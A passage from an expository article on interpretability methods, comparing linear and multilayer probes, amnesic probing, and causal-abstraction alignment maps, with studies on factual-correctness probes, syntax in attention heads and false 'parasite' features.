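
In another example, Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that predicts gravitational forces and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly. The structural probe involves a similar choice, since it predicts tree distance from squared vector distance.

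Relabelling can make a linear probe's accuracy uninformative, since any linear function of a representation defines some label that a linear probe predicts perfectly. The labels "mine" and "yours" are convincing because they follow from the rules of the game and changing them in the activations changes the network's moves. When an MLP does much better than a linear probe, it is worth looking for a second variable, such as whose turn it is, that reverses the label, and training a separate linear probe for each of its values.

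### Linear and multilayer probes in 2026

In some studies the choice makes no practical difference. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave language models written descriptions of someone turning left or right by various angles. Linear probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but were much less accurate for the direction the person ended up facing. In preliminary experiments, MLP probes led to the same conclusions, so the researchers used linear probes.

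Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, did find a difference. They tested whether probes could detect when a model's own answer to a factual question was correct. They trained the probes only on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and tested them on two other datasets. Each cell in the table gives the AUC of an MLP with three hidden layers, followed by that of linear discriminant analysis, the best linear method on the TriviaQA validation data.

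| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.65 / 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.69 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.60 |

The MLP did better in every case except Qwen on PopQA. There, an even simpler linear probe, which uses only the difference between the two classes' average vectors, reached 0.67. Its validation AUC was only 0.54, so nobody would have selected it in advance. PopQA is also a less reliable test, because its labels count a model's requests for clarification as wrong answers.

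Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the signal for correctness, but their labels make this less certain. To prevent the probes from using clues such as the length of an answer, they appended "True" or "False" to each answer and had the probe predict whether the appended word was right. The label is therefore positive when a correct answer is followed by "True" or a wrong one by "False", which is again the logic of XOR. If a model only represented correctness and the appended word along separate directions, a linear probe would fail, but an MLP probe could compute the label from those two directions.

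The linear probes scored above chance on TriviaQA, so the models evidently compute some of the comparison. But the MLP could score higher because it computes the rest itself, as with Othello-GPT. Training one linear probe on the inputs ending in "True" and another on those ending in "False" would help separate the two explanations. The difference in labels may also be one reason other researchers have found a single direction sufficient for detecting false answers.

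The MLP's gains on new datasets show that a more expressive probe need not generalise worse. But these probes had at least 643,000 training examples, and MLPs have done worse than linear probes when trained on a few hundred. Restricting the probe's input can even hurt generalisation. Bhandari and colleagues reduced Gemma's 2,304-dimensional vectors to the 64 directions that best captured the TriviaQA activations and retrained the MLP. It kept 85% of its above-chance AUC on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. With 16 directions, it kept about three quarters on TriviaQA and HaluEval, but its score on PopQA could not be distinguished from chance.

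## Information a probe can read and information the model uses

How much information is usable depends on who or what is using it. In most probing studies the user is the researcher, who trains a probe on labels the network never had. The network's next component may be unable to read what the probe reads. Even if it can, its trained weights may not use the information, or may use it in a way that never affects the output. Othello-GPT is a convincing case of a model using the information a probe reads, because Nanda and colleagues changed the activations and saw the predicted moves change, but many studies train a probe without running this kind of test.

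### Probes shaped like the network's own parts

Ivanova and colleagues had warned that a linear probe can understate what later layers can use. As a remedy, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe estimating how much information a component could extract should have the same architecture as that component. The probe family V is then the set of functions that the component could compute with any weights. A network's last layer is usually a linear map followed by a softmax, so under this principle its probe should be linear, while probes for other components generally should not be.

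They applied the principle to syntax. Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that see more than one word at a time, so they are where a network would have to relate one word to another. A head scores each pair of words i and j with two matrices, K and Q:

αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ)ᵀ (Q rⱼ)

A softmax then turns each word's scores into attention weights wᵢⱼ that sum to one. The probe does the same with its own K and Q, which have the same size as the network's but start from random values. To get the probability of a parse tree, it multiplies the weights along the tree's links and divides by the total over all possible trees:

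q(tree | r) = (product of wᵢⱼ over the tree's links) / (sum of such products over all trees)

A theorem about graphs gives the denominator without listing every tree. The probe gets some help from this last step, which no attention head performs.

The table gives the results for English sentences, whose trees contain an estimated 31.2 bits of information on average.

| Model | Best layer | Extracted by the probe (bits) | Share of the estimated total |
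|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |

A more restricted probe, with K equal to Q, recovered at most 23 bits. Its scores are the same in both directions, like the distances in Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, so such probes probably underestimated what a head could read. The attention-shaped probe did much worse on an untrained network with BERT's architecture, so training must have put the syntax into a form that a head can read.

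These results don't show whether any head reads the syntax tree. The probe learned its K and Q from parse trees, unlike BERT's heads. When Pimentel and colleagues put the attention weights of BERT's own heads into the same formula, none of the results closely resembled a syntax tree. The heads may each use part of the tree, or very little of it. The researchers describe their measure as an upper bound on what a component uses, but they don't know how loose the bound is. It also applies to only one head at a time, and several heads together could extract more than any one of them.

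### What the trained weights read out

A stricter test keeps the network's own weights. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared a trained linear probe with the model's unembedding, the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into scores for the next token. They applied both to every layer and measured how well each predicted the next token of a reference text, compared with a baseline that knew only how common each token was:

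decodable information = baseline's loss − trained probe's loss

used information = baseline's loss − unembedding's loss

The difference between the two scores is the information that a linear probe can read from a layer but the unembedding cannot. In the original model, decodable information was positive from the early layers onwards, while used information started below zero and caught up in later layers. Used information can be negative because the unembedding is a family of only one function, and that function's output always depends on the representation.

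Much of the gap in early layers may come from a mismatch of coordinates, since training fits the unembedding only to the last layer's vectors. Dai and colleagues therefore focus on how further training changes the scores. To study how to tell whether a mathematics problem had been in a model's training data, they trained a language model on such problems in several ways. Decodable information changed by at most 0.10 nats, but used information fell by as much as 0.83 nats in the later layers under two methods based on reinforcement learning. A researcher using only the linear probe would therefore have missed most of what the training did.

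"Used" overstates what this quantity measures. The network applies its unembedding directly only at the last layer, and later layers can transform or overwrite an earlier layer's vector before then. A high score shows that the output weights could read the information from that layer, but it doesn't show that the information changed an answer.

A probe can also do better than the model's own answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, probed language models for the answer to a problem before the models had written anything. On 10 of 16 tasks, the probe was more accurate than the models' written answers. Further training raised the accuracy of written answers on multiple-choice mathematics problems by up to 54 points, but the probe's by only 12.

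They interpret the probe's lead as reasoning ability that the models don't fully express. Part of the lead may come from the probe itself, which learned from labelled examples and could also adjust the embeddings of some special input tokens. On a randomly initialised network, the same method scored close to chance on most tasks. But it reached 55% and 57% on two multiple-choice logic tasks where chance is 25%, so the probe must have learned part of those tasks itself.

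### Properties the answer does not need

Networks also encode a lot of information that their current task doesn't require. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer to whether a particular object was present. In computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects, linear probes on the hidden states predicted the objects' colours, sizes and materials almost perfectly, including those of objects the question didn't mention.

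The model's final scores for "Yes" and "No" mainly contained information about things that change the answer, such as noise in the image. The scores for other tokens contained more information. If the question was about a blue sphere, for example, a probe on these scores could also predict the sphere's material and size. The model's output scores can therefore contain information about a property that has little to do with its answer.

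Whether such information is unnecessary depends on the task. A general-purpose model might need the sphere's material to answer a follow-up question, and that question isn't known in advance. But a high probe score for the material is no evidence that the model used it to decide between "Yes" and "No". Testing whether it did requires changing the representation.

### Removing what the probe found

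The simplest intervention deletes the direction that a linear probe uses. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

r′ = r − (r · w) w

The researcher then runs the rest of the network on r′. A large drop in task accuracy supposedly shows that the network needs the property, and no drop shows that it doesn't.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that after the direction a probe reads is deleted, a new probe can usually still read the property. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets, deleted the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on the altered vectors. In one transformer, probe accuracy was 100% before and after the deletion. Across the bracket task and two others, 58 of 60 runs stayed within 0.02 of their original score, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

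Suppose, for example, that a layer stores a binary property y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting the first coordinate disables that probe, but a new one can read the second copy. If the network also relies on the first copy, its accuracy collapses even though the layer still contains y. If it relies on the second, its accuracy doesn't change, even though it needs y. The effect of the deletion on accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network could do without y.

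Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes more. It uses iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Delete the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.
4. Run the network without all the deleted directions and see how its behaviour changes.

Jiang added a comparison with random sets of directions of the same size, because deleting dozens of directions can reduce accuracy whatever information they contain. Deleting the whole subspace instead of a single direction changed the conclusions considerably. In a pretrained Mamba model (a recurrent alternative to a transformer) fine-tuned to track whether a string contained an odd number of ones, deleting the single direction had reduced accuracy by 0.02%, while deleting the whole subspace removed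 almost all of the model's accuracy. The two main pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy when the subspace was deleted, compared with less than 3% when random directions were deleted.

In these experiments the property was also the answer the model had to give, so the network had to use it somewhere. The near-zero result from the single direction is therefore misleading. For other properties, a large drop after amnesic probing would be harder to interpret, because the deleted directions may also carry other information the network needs, and random directions are a fairly weak control for that.

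In every pretrained model that Jiang tested, probe accuracy peaked several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage, so choosing the layer with the best probe score would have missed the largest effect.

### Interchange interventions and alignment maps

Researchers can also swap a property's value for its value on another input instead of deleting the property. This is the usual method in causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. To test an algorithm that computes an intermediate variable v, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and applies an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to the vectors at some layer. The researcher then copies the coordinates assigned to v from the source to the base, converts the result back with φ⁻¹, and runs the rest of the network. The intervention succeeds if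 the output matches what the algorithm would produce on the base input with v set to its value on the source input. The share of interventions that succeed is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Training searches for the φ that maximises this accuracy, so φ has much the same role as a probe, and researchers have to decide how expressive it may be. They usually choose a rotation or another linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test is empty. For any network and any algorithm for the same task, some alignment map gives perfect accuracy, provided that:

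- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs have different vectors at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has vectors that lead to it;
- the network has enough neurons, in suitable layers, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one left over per layer;
- the network solves the task.

The proof uses φ as a kind of lookup table. Because every input has its own vector, φ can store the value of v in one coordinate and the input's identity in the others. After a swap, the coordinates describe the base input with a new value of v. The inverse map can send that combination to any unused vector for which the network gives the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption ensures that such a vector exists. The last assumption is necessary because, if the swap leaves v unchanged, the inverse returns the original vector, and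 the network must already give the right answer for it.

Injectivity therefore lets the alignment map do the algorithm's work, much as it let an unlimited probe compute the property itself.

### Alignments with untrained networks

A theorem that a map exists doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps to test this. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of objects and must decide whether the pairs either both match or both differ. The natural algorithm first compares the objects within each pair. With linear maps, this algorithm fitted the early layers much better than the third, which suggested that the network computed the comparisons early. With nonlinear maps, the fit was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network computed them. The most complex map still reached a fit of over 80% on a network with random weights.

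They also used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm's variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

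The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they don't solve their tasks, so the experiments show that the problem extends beyond the cases in the proof. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. Linear maps followed the model's own progress much more closely. The researchers see this as intuitive support for linear encoding but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

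The dilemma in their title is that a linear map may miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, while a sufficiently powerful map finds every variable everywhere. They compare it to the dispute over probe complexity, which they consider unresolved.

### Generalisation as a reply

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem. They are even willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, since the map gives control over the network's behaviour. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the behaviour. A good explanation should help predict what the network will do on new inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to do so. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task.

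The best evidence for their reply comes from the 2025 paper itself. The alignment map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. An ordinary held-out set did not reveal this failure, because the map reached high accuracy on new sentences with familiar names, even on random networks.

Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps easily learned the required alignments for every algorithm except one, whose variable is a copy of the first object. Accuracy for that algorithm stayed at about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their map. Geiger and colleagues also say that the maps failed to learn the alignments, but this is true only for that algorithm.

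### False features with linear maps

Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't fully remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can connect two directions that are unrelated in the network, as long as one separates the inputs and the other controls the output.

Suppose g is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and the network uses another coordinate, n, to choose a singular verb when n is negative and a plural verb when n is positive. Every subject in the experiment is singular, with n = −1. Now take the linear alignment map

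(g, n) → (g, n − 2g)

For a masculine subject, the second new coordinate is −1 + 2 = 1. If we replace its g with +1, the value for a feminine subject, keep the second coordinate at 1, and convert back, we get n = 1 + 2 = 3, so the network now produces a plural verb. This intervention makes the network appear to use gender to determine the verb's number, but that connection comes entirely from the map.

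In Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates produced this false feature. Rotations alone had weaker effects, although the paper proves that they can also produce false features under stricter conditions.

The same method found a "carry the one" variable in Llama-3.1-8B when the model added two-digit numbers. This is more worrying because a researcher could easily believe in it. Yet deleting its two dimensions reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For real subject-verb agreement, the two directions could coincide.

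The deletion test suits Sutter and colleagues' claim, which is about those two dimensions. Jiang's argument implies that the test cannot show that the model adds without representing the carry at all, since the same information may exist elsewhere in the layer.

### What both methods assume about form

A good score from a restricted probe shows that some function in its family can predict the property from the representation. If the family matches the functions a component can compute, the best achievable score also limits how well that component could predict the property from the same input. An intervention shows that a particular change to the activations changes the output. To describe that change to the activations as a change in the property, the researcher has to assume how the network encodes the property, as they also do when choosing a probe family.

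The assumption of linear encoding matters even when the intervention has no effect. Suppose a later MLP computes the XOR of two independent bits, and the output depends on that XOR. No linear probe can read the XOR before that MLP, so iterative nullspace projection stops before deleting anything, and the output stays the same. This would look like evidence that the network doesn't need the information, although the procedure removed none of it. Jiang leaves the removal of nonlinearly encoded properties as an open problem.

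Hiding a property from every possible probe would remove too much information. The altered representation would have to be statistically independent of the property. A word usually determines its part of speech, so making the representation independent of part of speech would destroy most of what identifies the word. The network would then make many mistakes, and nobody could tell whether they came from losing the part of speech or losing the word's identity.
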